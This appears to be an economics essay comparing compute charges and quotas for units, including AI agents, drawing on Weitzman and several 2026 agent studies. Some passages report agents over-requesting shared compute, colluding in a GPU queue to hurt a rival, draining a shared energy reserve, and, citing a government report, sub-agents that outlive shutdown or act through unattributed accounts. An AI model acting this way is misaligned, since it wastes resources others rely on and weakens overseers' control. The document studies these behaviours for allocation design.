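With a charge, the allocator also has to guess how strongly the unit will react. In the example a one-dollar shift moves the unit's draw by 20 thousand hours. Suppose this is only the average, and the actual response is f times as large, where f averages one, has variance δ² and is unrelated to η. In the letters used here, Weitzman's footnote on the subject gives

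Δ = σ²(b − d(1 + δ²))/(2b²).

The uncertainty enters only through d. An unpredictable response makes the unit's draws vary more. This does no harm if the opportunity cost is flat, but if it is rising, the largest draws displace very valuable work.

In the example, the charge loses its advantage when δ² reaches about 0.67. This would happen, for instance, if a one-dollar change in the charge altered the unit's compute use by under 4 thousand hours half the time and by over 36 thousand the other half. Few human teams are likely to respond so erratically, but an AI agent might if its sensitivity to a price depends on how someone words the task.

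*AllocBench* (Wang and Xu, 2026) gave agents streams of 60 tasks drawn from eight types. An agent could claim a few types, and it earned a point each time one of them came up. In one experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, each claim also had a price in points, which the model could see. In a version about coloured balls, Haiku claimed between 14 and 35 per cent of new types on first sight when claims were free, and between 1 and 6 per cent when they cost 24 points. In a version where it had to write code with each claim, it claimed 85 to 100 per cent on first sight at every price tested.

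Even in the ball game, Haiku responded too little to the charge. At 24 points, almost no claim earned back its charge, so the best policy would have finished near zero. When allowed five claims, Haiku lost an average of 62 points with the balls and 69 with the code. The test used 24 streams and one small model, and claiming task types isn't the same as buying GPU-hours. But an allocator who plans to charge agents should check that the charge affects what they do.

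The check can be slow. If the unit's weekly compute use has a standard deviation of 40 thousand hours, the allocator would need about 32 weeks at each of two prices a dollar apart before the 20-thousand-hour response was twice its standard error. Using data from several similar units whose use varies independently would reduce the time needed.

Weitzman's formula also assumes that the unit responds sensibly to its own circumstances and that only the allocator lacks information. If the unit in the example ignored the charge and used compute until another hour was worth nothing to it, as it would with no rule, the organisation would lose $409,000 a week, compared with $25,000 under the quota.

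### What the unit knows when it chooses

Weitzman wrote that even the engineers closest to production couldn't say beforehand what the cheapest method would be, and that a firm facing a price would find its best output by trial and error. His algebra describes the firm after it has found that output. An AI unit may have to decide how much compute to draw before it has found the best amount.

Suppose the unit has learnt only a share k of the variation in η when it chooses. A sensible unit responds only to the part it knows. The quota's result doesn't change, but under the charge the unit's use varies only with the known part, so the advantage of prices shrinks from Δ to kΔ. A disadvantage shrinks in the same proportion. If k is zero, the unit draws 100 thousand hours every week under either rule.

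For AI agents k may be small, at least before they start work. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models inspect 500 real software problems and predict how many tokens they would use to solve them. The highest correlation between predicted and actual use was 0.39, so a straight-line fit to the predictions explains at most 0.39², or about 15%, of the variation in actual use. If tokens were a fair stand-in for compute needs, k would be about 0.15, which would reduce the $16,000 advantage to about $2,400.

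Needs are hard to predict partly because the same agent can use very different numbers of tokens on the same problem. Of four runs, the one that used the most tokens typically used twice as many as the one that used the fewest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. Experts' ratings of the problems' difficulty were also of limited help, as their rank correlation with the tokens used was only 0.32. Predicting uses tokens too, and two of the eight models used more than twice as many on the prediction as on the task.

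The kΔ result assumes that the unit allows for the error in its estimate of η. If it treats a noisy estimate as exact, it draws too much when the estimate is too high and too little when it is too low. When the noise has variance v, this lowers Δ by v(b + d)/(2b²), which in the example is $16,000 times v. A typical error of $1, against real swings of $2, is enough to remove the charge's $16,000 lead. Such an estimate still contains 80 per cent of the available information, and if the unit discounted it properly, the charge would keep $12,800 of that lead. Error in the estimate can therefore reverse the ranking only if the unit fails to allow for it.

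All eight models in the study by Bai and colleagues predicted too few tokens. Newer models tend to overestimate, at least when predicting time. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three of them how many minutes each of 222 tasks would take, and timed the tasks in separate runs. GPT-5.6 Sol's forecast was too high for 83 per cent of the tasks, GPT-6 Astra's for 66 per cent and Claude Fable 5.1's for 63 per cent. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8. Sol's forecasts averaged about three times its running time, for short and long tasks alike. An allocator could correct most of that bias by dividing Sol's forecasts by three, but it couldn't remove the scatter around the average.

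Some of what an agent knows about its own work is not private. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also asked the agents how long a finished task had taken. Sol was typically within 7 per cent when it could see its full record of the work. When the researchers removed time stamps and similar clues, its estimates were typically wrong by a factor of more than five, mostly because of very short tasks. Sol had been reading the time from a log that the allocator's software could also have read.

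*TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) presents software that learns from records of earlier runs to forecast an agent's token use without consulting the agent. The researchers tested it with six models on four sets of tasks. Before a task began, its average error was about 2 per cent larger than that of the best rival method, and the rivals included the agents' own predictions. During a run, its error in predicting the remaining tokens was 28 per cent smaller than the best rival's. On tasks the researchers had run many times, they also compared ranges forecast at the start that were meant to contain the actual total 90 per cent of the time. The software's ranges contained it 82 per cent of the time, and the agents' own ranges 53 per cent.

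A charge's advantage comes only from what the unit knows and the allocator does not. An allocator with a forecaster this good can learn little from an agent about how many tokens a task will take. But the agent, or the people who direct it, may still know much more than the allocator about whether the result will be worth having, and η includes that too.

### Agents that keep expecting to finish

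A unit can learn more about its needs as it works. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested how well agents do this, using five models: GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3 235B. They worked in four environments:

- Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes
- Search-R1, in which the agent looks up facts in several steps
- SWE-bench, a set of real software faults to repair
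- Warehouse, a simulated supply chain with limits on money, time and storage space

The researchers recorded every step as each model attempted its tasks with no budget limit. They then replayed each recording up to a given point, told the model how much it had used, and asked how much more it would need. The model could answer with a range or say the task was impossible within the budget. Because the questions came after the run, the tokens spent on estimating didn't count towards the total.

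In all twenty pairings of model and environment, the models underestimated the remaining budget more often than they overestimated it. Weaker models were more optimistic. On tasks that succeeded, the share of predicted ranges containing the right answer varied from zero for Qwen3 in Search-R1 to 50 per cent for Gemini in Warehouse. On runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted that success was possible more than 70 per cent of the time after using 60 per cent of the budget. Most of the change in these predictions came in the last fifth of the budget.

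Training reduced some of these errors. Lin and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on Sokoban. Worked examples alone raised its accuracy about whether a task was feasible from 25.5 to about 90 per cent. After further training by reward, its ranges contained the right amount 47 per cent of the time, up from 10.5 per cent before any training. The same method reached 57 per cent in Search-R1 and 79 per cent in Warehouse, although Lin and colleagues present 47 per cent as a ceiling. What the models learnt in one environment carried over poorly to another.

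If agents always believe they are nearly finished, a manager who sets quotas from their estimates will set the quotas too low, and each agent will then report that it needs a little more. A charge won't reliably fix this, because such an agent also believes that the next hour is worth buying. To an outside observer, it looks like a unit that wants more compute than its work needs.

The late warnings were still useful. The researchers calculated that stopping each run as soon as the model declared it impossible would have saved between 28 per cent (Opus) and 64 per cent (GPT-5.2) of the tokens used on failed runs, and reduced the overall success rate by between 1.6 and 4.2 percentage points. If 40 of every 100 runs fail and all runs use about the same number of tokens, saving half the tokens on the failures frees a fifth of the compute but loses two to four successes. Whether that is worthwhile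 depends on what else the organisation could do with the compute. The agent lacks that information unless someone provides it or charges a price for compute that reflects it.

Agents can also overlook information they already have. In *ComputeWise*, Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues (2026) gave eight models research tasks and a fixed set of simulated GPUs, which returned the recorded results of real experiments after the same delays as in the originals. The agents used 52 per cent of their GPU time on work the answer required and 22 per cent on work it didn't, and left the GPUs idle for the other 26 per cent. The researchers had picked tasks on which agents persistently waste time, so agents probably waste less on average across all research.

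In one task, Claude Opus 5.5 had to choose among nine methods for training a language model. It was clear within half an hour that eight couldn't meet the stated standard, but Opus ran all fifty available experiments to the end. This took 19 hours, when a careful schedule needed only 4. Opus gave the right answer and kept the GPUs busy 93 per cent of the time. Telling agents to keep every GPU busy raised the share of unneeded work from 21 to 26 per cent. Software that made the agent plan first, and then stopped experiments as they became unnecessary, removed over 80 per cent of the extra time. For units like these, better software may save more compute than the choice between a charge and a quota.

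### One budget, several problems

The marginal-value curve is based on the assumption that a unit gives its hours to its most useful jobs first. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *R³-Bench*, tested whether AI models can do this when six problems share one budget. They used fifty sets of problems in each of mathematics, competitive programming and abstract reasoning, and each set had three easy problems, two medium ones and a hard one. The budget limited output tokens in some tests and actions with software tools in others. They first measured how much each model used with no limit, then allowed it either 20 or 80 per cent of that.

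They also gave each model every problem on its own, five times at each of several budget levels, and used the results to work out which split of the shared budget would have produced the most correct answers. Across six models, this hindsight split beat the model's own in 71 of 72 comparisons and tied in the other. In the tests without tools, it would have produced an average of 1.16 more correct answers out of six. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 0.60 programming problems per set with 20 per cent of its usual tokens, while the hindsight split would have given 1.88.

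Part of the gap comes from hindsight alone. The researchers chose their split after seeing which attempts succeeded. Each average was based on only five attempts, so picking the best of many makes it look better than it is.

Dividing the budget into six equal parts needs no hindsight. With 80 per cent of the usual tokens, equal shares did better than the model's own split for at least three of the six models. This slightly overstates how well equal shares did, because a problem counted as solved if any recorded attempt had solved it within a sixth of the budget. With 20 per cent, equal shares were often too small to be useful. GPT-5.5, for example, would have had six tokens for each abstract-reasoning problem.

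The order of the problems provides cleaner evidence. The researchers shuffled the problems, so the first was no more valuable than the last. Yet every model without tools did worse on the sixth problem than on the first, at both budget levels. With the tighter budget, the first problem took between 20.5 and 52.9 per cent of the tokens that the researchers could attribute to a specific problem, while an equal share would be about 17 per cent.

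When the models had tools and little budget, most of them failed on problems in the hindsight split mainly because they had spent the budget elsewhere. This explained 66 per cent of such failures for GPT-5.5 and 95 per cent for Tencent's Hy-3. With a looser budget, several models more often stopped work on a problem halfway. Wang and colleagues then had three models look at every problem once before spending more on any of them. This raised the programming scores of all three, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rising from 2.60 to 4.10 answers out of six. In the other two subjects it sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

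So an allocator can't assume that one large quota for six jobs is better than six small ones. Pooling lets a unit move hours to the jobs where they are most useful, but these models often moved them to whichever jobs came first. A charge might make the task easier, because the agent could compare each job with the price instead of with the five other jobs. However, the experiment didn't include prices, and Haiku's behaviour when writing code is a reason to doubt that they would help.

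### How long a mistake lasts

The choice of rule matters less when the allocator can revise it sooner. If the allocator could tell after one day whether the week was strong or weak, and reset the rule immediately, only a seventh of each loss would remain, and the advantage of prices would fall from $16,000 to about $2,300.

A charge makes η easier to work out from the meter, because the unit draws more compute in a strong week than in a weak one. Under the quota its use never changes, so the allocator can't infer η from metered use. Weitzman observed that a centre can learn from actual output if it sets prices, and from actual operating costs if it sets quantities. A cluster automatically records GPU-hours, but not what they were worth.

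The allocator could use this information to set each week's charge at what the last hour cost the organisation the week before, but this can make its errors grow. In a series of strong weeks the charge would go from $5 to $6.20, $5.48 and $5.91, and settle at the correct $5.75. Each error is d/b times the previous one, in the opposite direction. If the opportunity cost rises fast, d/b is 3 and the errors grow. After a strong week at $5 the allocator would charge $11, the unit would cut its draw to 20 thousand hours, and the next charge would be zero. The allocator could calculate the correct charge of $6.50 directly only if it knew b.

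Units may also anticipate the revisions. Pizer and Prest (2020), in *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating*, studied a regulator that revises its policy when firms can carry emission permits between periods. They found that which rule does better then depends on which changes the firms expect, not on the slopes. A unit might similarly put off work because it expects a lower charge next week, or use up a quota it doesn't need because it expects the allocator to base the next one on past use.

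Revising an estimate works best on tasks made up of many short steps. Ouyang and colleagues built a forecaster that updates its estimate after every model call. When they replayed recorded runs, a budget adjusted to match these updates used 21 per cent fewer tokens than a fixed budget that let the same share of runs finish.

GPU reservations are less flexible. The experiments in *AIProver* took different amounts of time on different systems, but the paper counts 144 GPU-hours for each because "the reservation is what was consumed". In the tests by Pakhomov and colleagues, the GPUs stayed reserved until the agent gave its answer, and a single job could last 8.1 hours. They also cite a 104-hour training campaign whose jobs held their GPUs for 93 per cent of the available time, while the chips' reported utilisation was about 75 per cent.

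A unit that buys a reservation in effect sets its own quota, so k should measure what the unit knows on the day it books. If it has to book on Monday and knows only half of what it will know by Wednesday, the charge's advantage over a quota is $8,000 instead of $16,000. Shorter bookings would recover some of the difference.

A long training run can commit an organisation even without a reservation, because engineers can pause it at a checkpoint but will seldom want to abandon it. The run in the earlier example needs 100,000 GPU-hours and is worth $600,000 only if it finishes, so at the start each hour is worth $6. After 80,000 hours, the remaining 20,000 bring in the full $600,000, or $30 an hour. Raising the charge to $12 an hour would have prevented the run on the first day, but at this stage it can at most delay the run, if the result can wait for a cheaper week.

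## Units that want more compute than their work needs

So far, each unit has valued a GPU-hour at what the resulting work is worth to the organisation. Real units may value it more. A manager may want a large cluster for the status it brings. An AI agent whose instructions mention only its own score will value compute by how much it raises that score, even if the organisation cares more about another agent's task. The *holding bias*, h, is how much more a GPU-hour is worth to a unit than to the organisation, in dollars.

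The bias can come from mistakes as well as greed. The agents that Lin and colleagues tested kept expecting to finish soon, so they would also buy too many hours.

### An extra dollar per hour

A unit with a holding bias that pays a charge of p draws compute until its own inflated valuation falls to p:

q = 20 × (10 + η + h − p).

The biased unit therefore draws h/b more than an unbiased unit would, in both strong and weak weeks. If h is $1, that is 20 thousand extra GPU-hours a week. Including the bias in Weitzman's algebra adds an expected loss of h²(b + d)/(2b²). In the example, this is $16,000 a week, which is exactly the advantage the charge had over the quota.

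The quota of 100 thousand hours works as before. Units would like more than their quota whether or not they have a bias.

| | $5 charge, no bias | $5 charge, $1 bias | $6 charge, $1 bias | Quota of 100, any bias above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use, weak or strong week (thousand GPU-hours) | 60 or 140 | 80 or 160 | 60 or 140 | 100 |
| Average excess holding | 7.5 | 20 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| Average loss per week | $9,000 | $25,000 | $9,000 | $25,000 |

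If the allocator knows about the bias, it can raise the charge by h, to $6, and the unit goes back to drawing 60 or 140 thousand hours. The same increase corrects any number of units, provided they all have the same bias.

Whether a quota avoids the bias depends on how the allocator sets its size. If the allocator sees the biased unit use an average of 120 thousand hours at $5 and grants it a quota of that size, the quota includes the bias and costs the organisation the same extra $16,000 a week.

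### Bias that the allocator can't see

Usually the allocator will know the bias only roughly, or it will vary from week to week. It can add the average bias to the charge, but some variation remains. Let τ² (tau squared) be the variance of that remainder, and suppose it has nothing to do with η. The charge now misses the true need by

ηd/(b(b + d)) + h/b,

where h is the remaining bias. Squaring, averaging and subtracting from the quota's loss gives

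Δ = [σ²(b − d) − τ²(b + d)]/(2b²).

The charge does better than the quota only if τ²/σ² is below (b − d)/(b + d). In the example this limit is 0.25. Since σ is $2, a typical hidden bias of $1 makes the two rules equally bad. The penalty has the same form as the penalty for a unit that trusts a noisy estimate of its own needs, because in both cases the unit buys or gives up hours for reasons unrelated to their worth.

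How much the hidden bias can vary before the quota does better depends on the slopes. If d is zero, the charge does better until the bias varies as much as the value of the work. If d is greater than b, the quota does better even with no bias.

Ranking the rules by excess holding gives a slightly different result from ranking them by losses. Suppose the remaining bias is equally likely to be plus or minus $1. Both rules then lose $25,000 a week, but average excess holding is 10 thousand hours under the charge and 12.5 thousand under the quota, so an allocator who cared only about surplus compute would prefer the charge. The charge's losses come mostly from a few large misses of 35 thousand hours, half of which are shortages.

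### What the meter leaves out

Weitzman argued that producers can distort what they tell the centre beforehand but cannot disguise the facts once a plan is running, so long as the centre can monitor it accurately. This is less reassuring for compute, because metered hours show how much compute a unit wanted, and if the unit has a holding bias, they don't show how much those hours were worth to the organisation.

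Suppose a unit draws an average of 120 thousand hours at a charge of $5 an hour, when the allocator expected 100 thousand. Its work may be worth a dollar an hour more than the allocator thought, in which case the right charge is about $5.38. Or it may have a holding bias of a dollar an hour, in which case the right charge is $6. The meter readings are the same in both cases, and choosing the wrong explanation costs an extra $6,250 a week whichever one is true.

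The same problem affects the swings around the average. In the example, the charge beats the quota if bias accounts for less than a fifth of the variance in the unit's draws at a fixed charge, but the allocator can't tell the share from usage logs. It has to look at the work, for example by withholding some hours in randomly chosen weeks and comparing the output. If the output hardly suffers, much of the demand was bias. This is slow, and someone has to value the output, which a charge was supposed to make unnecessary.

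### Padded requests

Many allocators set quotas by asking units what they need, which lets units bias the quotas through their requests. Weitzman thought that prices and quantities both give producers a clear incentive to distort information at the planning stage. With compute, a unit that expects a quota overstates its needs to get a bigger one, while a unit that expects to pay understates them, because the allocator sets a lower charge when it believes demand is low that week.

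Units without a holding bias may still pad their requests. If hours are free, a unit that thinks only about its own work has a reason to ask for up to 160 thousand hours in a weak week, when it needs only 75 thousand.

An allocator who believes every request can do worse than one who never asks. If the unit always claims that the week is strong, it always gets 125 thousand hours. That is the right amount in strong weeks but 50 thousand hours too many in weak ones, so the average loss is $50,000 a week. The fixed quota of 100 thousand hours loses half as much. If the allocator instead sets a charge and the unit always claims that the week is weak, the charge is always $4.25. The unit then draws 30 thousand hours too many in strong weeks, and the average loss is $18,000 a week, twice the loss under a fixed charge of $5.

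Padding does no harm if it is constant and the allocator knows its size. If a unit always adds 30,000 hours to its true need, the allocator subtracts them, and the quota is right every week. The quota then does better than the charge, which still loses $9,000.

Trouble starts when the padding varies. Let ω (omega) be the standard deviation of the padding, in thousand GPU-hours, after the allocator has subtracted the average, and suppose the padding is unrelated to true need. The loss from a quota based on requests is then

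½(b + d)ω².

This loss is larger than the charge's when ω is above σd/(b(b + d)), which is 15 thousand hours in the example. When ω is above 25 thousand hours, the allocator does worse by taking requests at face value than by having no requests.

A careful allocator would move the quota only part of the way from 100 thousand towards each corrected request, and less far if the padding were more erratic. If it chooses the best fixed fraction, the request-based quota does better than the charge until ω reaches 18.75 thousand hours. But units can learn the fraction. If an allocator is known to cut every request by a fifth, a unit can get what it wants by asking for a quarter more.

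A hidden holding bias makes requests compare better with the charge, because the charge performs worse too. With τ at $1, the charge loses $25,000 a week, and even requests taken at face value lose less as long as ω is below 25 thousand. The choice then depends on whether units vary more in how they exaggerate or in how much they like compute. An allocator can check exaggeration against later use if some units sometimes return hours, but that is hard if every unit uses whatever it gets.

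### Holding on for fear of losing access

A unit may also keep compute that it doesn't need now because it doubts that it could get the compute back later. This *precautionary holding* can produce a holding bias even in a unit that doesn't value compute for its own sake.

Suppose the unit in the example is in a weak week and pays $5 an hour. If it were sure of getting released hours back, it would cut its use to 60 thousand hours. Now suppose that an hour it releases has an even chance of being unavailable next week, and that next week has an even chance of being strong. Keeping an hour costs the unit $5 minus what the hour is worth to it this week. The unit gains from keeping the hour only if next week is strong and the hour would otherwise have been unavailable. A unit that looks one week ahead keeps 76 thousand hours, the point at which keeping the last hour costs 80 cents and brings an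 expected gain of 80 cents.

The fear leads the unit to take an additional 16 thousand hours, which brings it almost exactly to its true need of 75 thousand in a weak week. Without the fear, a unit facing a $5 charge gives up too much in weak weeks. The fear therefore cuts the charge's average loss from $9,000 to about $4,500 a week. An auditor would still call the additional hours hoarding, since the unit is paying more for them than they are worth to its current work.

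The lucky correction disappears if the organisation can rent compute at a steady $5. The true need in a weak week is then 60 thousand hours, so all 16 thousand are excess and cost $6,400 that week. The fear of losing hours can also be self-fulfilling, because released hours really are hard to get back if other units keep theirs for the same reason. A unit that was certain to lose any hours it released would keep about 87 thousand in a weak week.

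According to SemiAnalysis, some customers would not give up their on-demand GPUs in early 2026. They were probably right to worry about getting them back, because there was nothing left to rent. Inside an organisation, the allocator can reduce this worry by promising that a unit which releases hours this week can have them back next week at the same charge. The promise has to hold even in busy weeks, when another unit will have to give up the hours.

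Under a free quota, no payment offsets the fear. The unit already has no reason to release useful hours, and the fear gives it a reason to keep idle ones too.

### Five agents and one server

The formulas do not establish whether AI agents have a holding bias or how large it is. A direct test would give an agent more compute than its task could use and see whether it returned any. The experiments below provide only indirect evidence.

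In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had five agents share a simulated server. The agents handled images, text, video, code and voice. The server could supply 20 TFLOPS (trillion arithmetic operations per second) in each of five rounds, and each agent asked for between 2 and 8. If the requests totaled 20 or less, every agent received its full request. Otherwise, the server *throttled* everyone, multiplying each request by (20/total)².

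The square makes over-requesting wasteful. If all five units ask for 4, they use the server's full capacity of 20, but if they all ask for 8, each receives only 2 and half the capacity goes unused.

Even so, an agent that wants only compute for itself should always ask for 8. Suppose the other four ask for 4 each. By asking for 8 instead of 4, the fifth agent raises its own share from 4 to about 5.6 and cuts each of the others' shares to 2.8. Asking for 8 is best whatever the others do. Each agent's quality score rose with any extra compute it received, so over-requesting was the best way to get a high score.

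Huang and colleagues tested three prompts. The first ranked the agent's own quality above avoiding throttling, the second reversed the order, and the third stated both goals without ranking them. The second and third prompts led to less waste than the first, but throttling continued under all three. Agents saw reports on the allocations and reductions after each round, and some still refused to lower their requests. The researchers interpret this as relying on others to cut back.

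With the first prompt, the agents were mostly doing what they were told. With the second, five agents that put the server first could have asked for 4 each and never triggered the throttle. A taste for compute would explain why they didn't, but so would poor coordination, since an agent that expects the others to ask for 3 may think it can safely ask for 8. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because more compute always improved the score. An agent that kept asking for 8 even though its score stopped improving at 4 would be much better evidence of a taste for compute.

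For an allocator, the cause of the holding bias matters less than whether the prompt can fix it. Rewriting the prompt reduced the bias, but not enough. If that result carries over to larger systems, telling agents to be considerate will shrink the bias but leave an unknown amount, which is the τ² in the formula.

### A queue where favours cost $80

In another experiment in the same paper, three agents named A, B and C competed for one GPU. Each had a job with a six-hour stage followed by a four-hour stage. The first 20 GPU hours cost $30 each, and the next 24 cost $150 each. Every agent started with $180, just enough for the first stage at the low price, and earned $500 for completing it. The second stage would cost $600 at the high price, so an agent could finish only if it got cheap hours for both stages.

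The agents took turns in the order A, B, C. An agent that had just finished a stage could use a "guarantee" to move one other agent to the front of the queue while going to the back itself. This was free in one version and cost $80 in the other.

Over six trials, A used the guarantee after its first stage four times, always to help C. C often helped A in return. When guarantees were free, A and C tended to take turns until they had used all 20 cheap hours, and B could not finish. When guarantees cost $80, the alliance was usually brief. A finished both stages, C finished only one, and the queue then passed to B. Huang and colleagues report that the fee led to fewer "monopolization failures", but they don't give the number for each version.

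The fee looks less successful when measured by finished jobs. Without guarantees, the three agents would each complete the first stage, using 18 cheap hours in total, and none could afford to go on. The free guarantee let two jobs finish, the most that 20 cheap hours allow. With the fee, only A's job finished. Four cheap hours were left when B's turn came, too few for its six-hour stage, and B couldn't pay the high price. This isn't monopolisation under the paper's definition, which requires a group to use up all the cheap hours, but it is a worse result than the free guarantee for an organisation that wants completed jobs.

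The agents need not have wanted compute for its own sake to behave this way. They had instructions to maximise their own profit, and none took more GPU time than its job required. A and C coordinated rather well, which hurt B. In one log, A wrote that helping C made no difference to its own profit but "introduces instability for my competitors at no cost to me". That is closer to a desire to disadvantage rivals than a desire for compute, and the researchers had told A to be selfish.

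The experiment does suggest that agents notice a price. A would have gained nothing from its later favours to C, and it stopped granting them once they cost money. The evidence is weak because there were only six trials, but it is more encouraging for charges than Claude Haiku's indifference to prices when it had to write code.

### Draining a shared reserve

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, studied a resource that runs down over time. Four copies of one AI model each played an electricity user who generated some electricity and had a private battery. They shared a 60-kilowatt-hour energy reserve, which started half full, and together needed 11 kilowatt-hours from it each night. The reserve refilled during the day, fastest when it was half full. Once empty, it gained only what the users chose to contribute.

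The researchers changed only the refill speed. They tested three models, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3, and ran each version ten times per model, with 24 rounds in each run. The agents couldn't communicate and didn't know how many rounds there would be.

| Fastest possible refill per round | Average shortfall below the half-full level, across the three models |
|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0% |
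| 11 kWh | 0 to 0.5% |
| 10 kWh | 13 to 36% |
| 9.17 kWh | 39 to 58% |

At the slowest refill rate, the agents emptied the reserve almost completely in 29 of the 30 runs. They bore the cost themselves, because they had to buy expensive grid power, between 93 and 99 per cent of it in the second half of the run.

They could have avoided this by cutting their demand modestly. At the slowest rate, the reserve initially fell short of demand by 1.83 kilowatt-hours a night, less than half a kilowatt-hour per user, and each user could switch off up to 3 kilowatt-hours of flexible demand. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated what purely self-interested users would do. Such users would preserve the reserve if they gave each round 95 per cent of the weight of the one before, but at 90 per cent they would drain it about as badly as the models did. So selfishness alone doesn't explain the result,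 and the models behaved as if they were impatient.

A desire for energy itself is an unlikely explanation, partly because the rules prevented agents from stockpiling from the reserve. No agent could request more than the demand it had left after using its own battery and switching off flexible load. All three models also kept the reserve healthy when refilling could match demand.

The agents were partly doing what they were told, since the prompt told each one to keep its own electricity supply going and never asked it to protect the reserve. But the prompt also said that heavy use would reduce future capacity "for everyone, including you", and that the agent's aim was to maintain its supply for as long as the run lasted, so the agents failed at the task they had been given. The researchers say they can't tell whether the cause was limited planning, a poor grasp of how the reserve refilled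 or a failure to coordinate. More reasoning effort reduced Gemini's average shortfall from 46 to 10 per cent, which suggests that planning was at least part of its problem. It made no clear difference to the other two models.

The study applies better to a shared pot of credits or tokens that has to last several months than to time on a cluster, because a kilowatt-hour left in the reserve helps it refill, while a GPU-hour left unused tonight is lost. An allocator managing a shared pot should worry about units that draw on it too early, even if none of them wants more than its work can use.

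### Refusing an hour and billing for it

In both the server and the reserve, a cap would have stopped the damage without changing the agents' preferences. A limit of 4 TFLOPS per agent would prevent throttling under any prompt. A limit of about 2.3 kilowatt-hours per user would keep total withdrawals at or below the reserve's maximum refill at the slowest rate, if the reserve keeps its full capacity. Neither study tested such limits, though Huang and colleagues suggest that hard constraints may be necessary. The limits would also ignore differences in need. For example, a video agent could make better use of 6 TFLOPS than a text agent could of 4.

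A scheduler enforces a quota by not running jobs that would exceed it, so the quota limits a unit's compute whether or not the unit understands it, agrees with it or has a large holding bias. Under a charge, the unit can still run the job, so the charge reduces its use only if it wants to avoid paying.

Units can mind a charge to different degrees. A unit that treats each dollar of the charge as if it were 80 cents will respond to a $5 charge as if it were $4. It draws 20 thousand hours too many, just like a unit with a $1 holding bias. To correct this, the allocator has to raise the charge to $6.25, compared with $6 for the unit with the holding bias. If a unit doesn't mind the charge at all, no increase will correct its demand.

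Weitzman notes that quotas also have a great advantage over prices when it is expensive to measure an activity continuously but cheap to check whether it has reached a given level. This is rarely a problem on a cluster, where software already logs every GPU-hour, though it can be harder to tell which unit used it.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), describes several ways an organisation can lose track of its agents. An agent may act through an account that several people share or that belongs to nobody in particular. It may start sub-agents that keep running after someone has shut it down. It may also ask a second agent to do something that only the second has permission to do. The report's recommended remedies include time limits on agents and platform-wide limits on the number of sub-agents running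 at once and the resources they consume.

These gaps weaken both quotas and charges. If every agent has its own quota, a unit can get more compute by starting more agents, so the quota has to cover the unit and everything it starts. Under a charge, a unit gains nothing by starting extra agents as long as it is billed for their hours, but hours used through a shared account may not be billed to anyone. A forgotten sub-agent is worse under a charge, because it keeps using compute and adding to a bill that nobody reads, whereas under a quota it stops when the unit's hours run out.

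## Many units sharing one cluster

A cluster usually serves many units, and the cost to the organisation of one unit's hours depends on how much the others use. The allocator can set one charge for everyone or give each unit its own quota. With several units, a common charge has the added advantage of moving compute from units that have little use for it this week to units that have a lot. Unexpected changes in the units' needs may also partly cancel out, so that total use swings less than each unit's use.

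### Twenty small units

Replace the unit in the running example with 20 identical smaller ones. At $5 per GPU-hour they draw 100 thousand hours a week between them on average, as the single unit did, which is 5 thousand each. For each small unit,

marginal value = 10 + η − q,

where q is its own use in thousand GPU-hours. This line is 20 times steeper than before, because another thousand hours is a large addition for a small unit. From here on, b describes all the units together and stays at 0.05: if they share an extra thousand hours equally, the value of the next hour falls by five cents. Each unit has its own η, which is still $2 up or down. The opportunity cost depends on the total and rises fast (d = 0.15). With a single unit, this was the case in which the quota did better by $80,000 a week.

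Suppose ten units have a strong week and ten have a weak one. With quotas of 5 thousand hours each, the total is right, but the strong units get too few hours and the weak ones too many. The last hour is worth $7 to a strong unit and $3 to a weak one. Under a $5 charge, each strong unit draws the 7 thousand hours it needs and each weak unit draws the 3 thousand it needs. The total is still 100 thousand, so the units displace no additional work elsewhere. The 2 thousand hours that move from each weak unit to a strong one are worth $8,000 to the weak unit and $12,000 to the strong one, so the ten transfers gain the organisation $40,000.

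If all 20 units need more compute than usual in the same week, none has any to spare for the others. Under the charge, their total use rises to 140 thousand hours when the right amount is 110 thousand. This excess does as much harm as it would if one large unit had used it.

Weitzman noted that a common price leads high-cost firms to produce less and low-cost firms to produce more, without the centre having to know which is which. He added that this advantage alone doesn't justify using a price, because an error in total output can outweigh the gain from dividing production efficiently.

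### How far the total swings

The correlation ρ (rho) measures how closely two units' values of η move together. It is 1 if they always match and 0 if they are unrelated. For n identical units with the same ρ between every pair, Weitzman's formula becomes

Δ = σ²/(2b) − (dσ²/(2b²)) × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

Correlation doesn't affect the first term, which stays at $40,000 a week in the example. It changes only the loss from swings in the total, which is now multiplied by the bracket. If ρ is 1, the bracket equals 1 and the formula is the same as for a single unit. If the units are unrelated, the bracket shrinks to 1/n.

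| Correlation of needs, ρ | Standard deviation of total use under the charge (thousand GPU-hours) | Δ if the opportunity cost rises fast (d = 0.15) | Δ if it rises slowly (d = 0.03) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | $34,000 | $39,000 |
| 0.1 | 15 | $23,000 | $37,000 |
| 0.3 | 23 | about zero | $32,000 |
| 0.9 | 38 | −$69,000 | $18,000 |
| 1 | 40 | −$80,000 | $16,000 |

The charge does better than quotas at any correlation ρ when the opportunity cost rises slowly. If the opportunity cost rises fast, the ranking depends on ρ and changes just below ρ = 0.3.

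Adding units helps the charge only up to a point, because the bracket can't fall below ρ. Even with thousands of units, the charge beats the quota only if ρ is below b/d, which is a third in the steep case. With two units, the quota does better by $20,000 even if the units' needs are unrelated.

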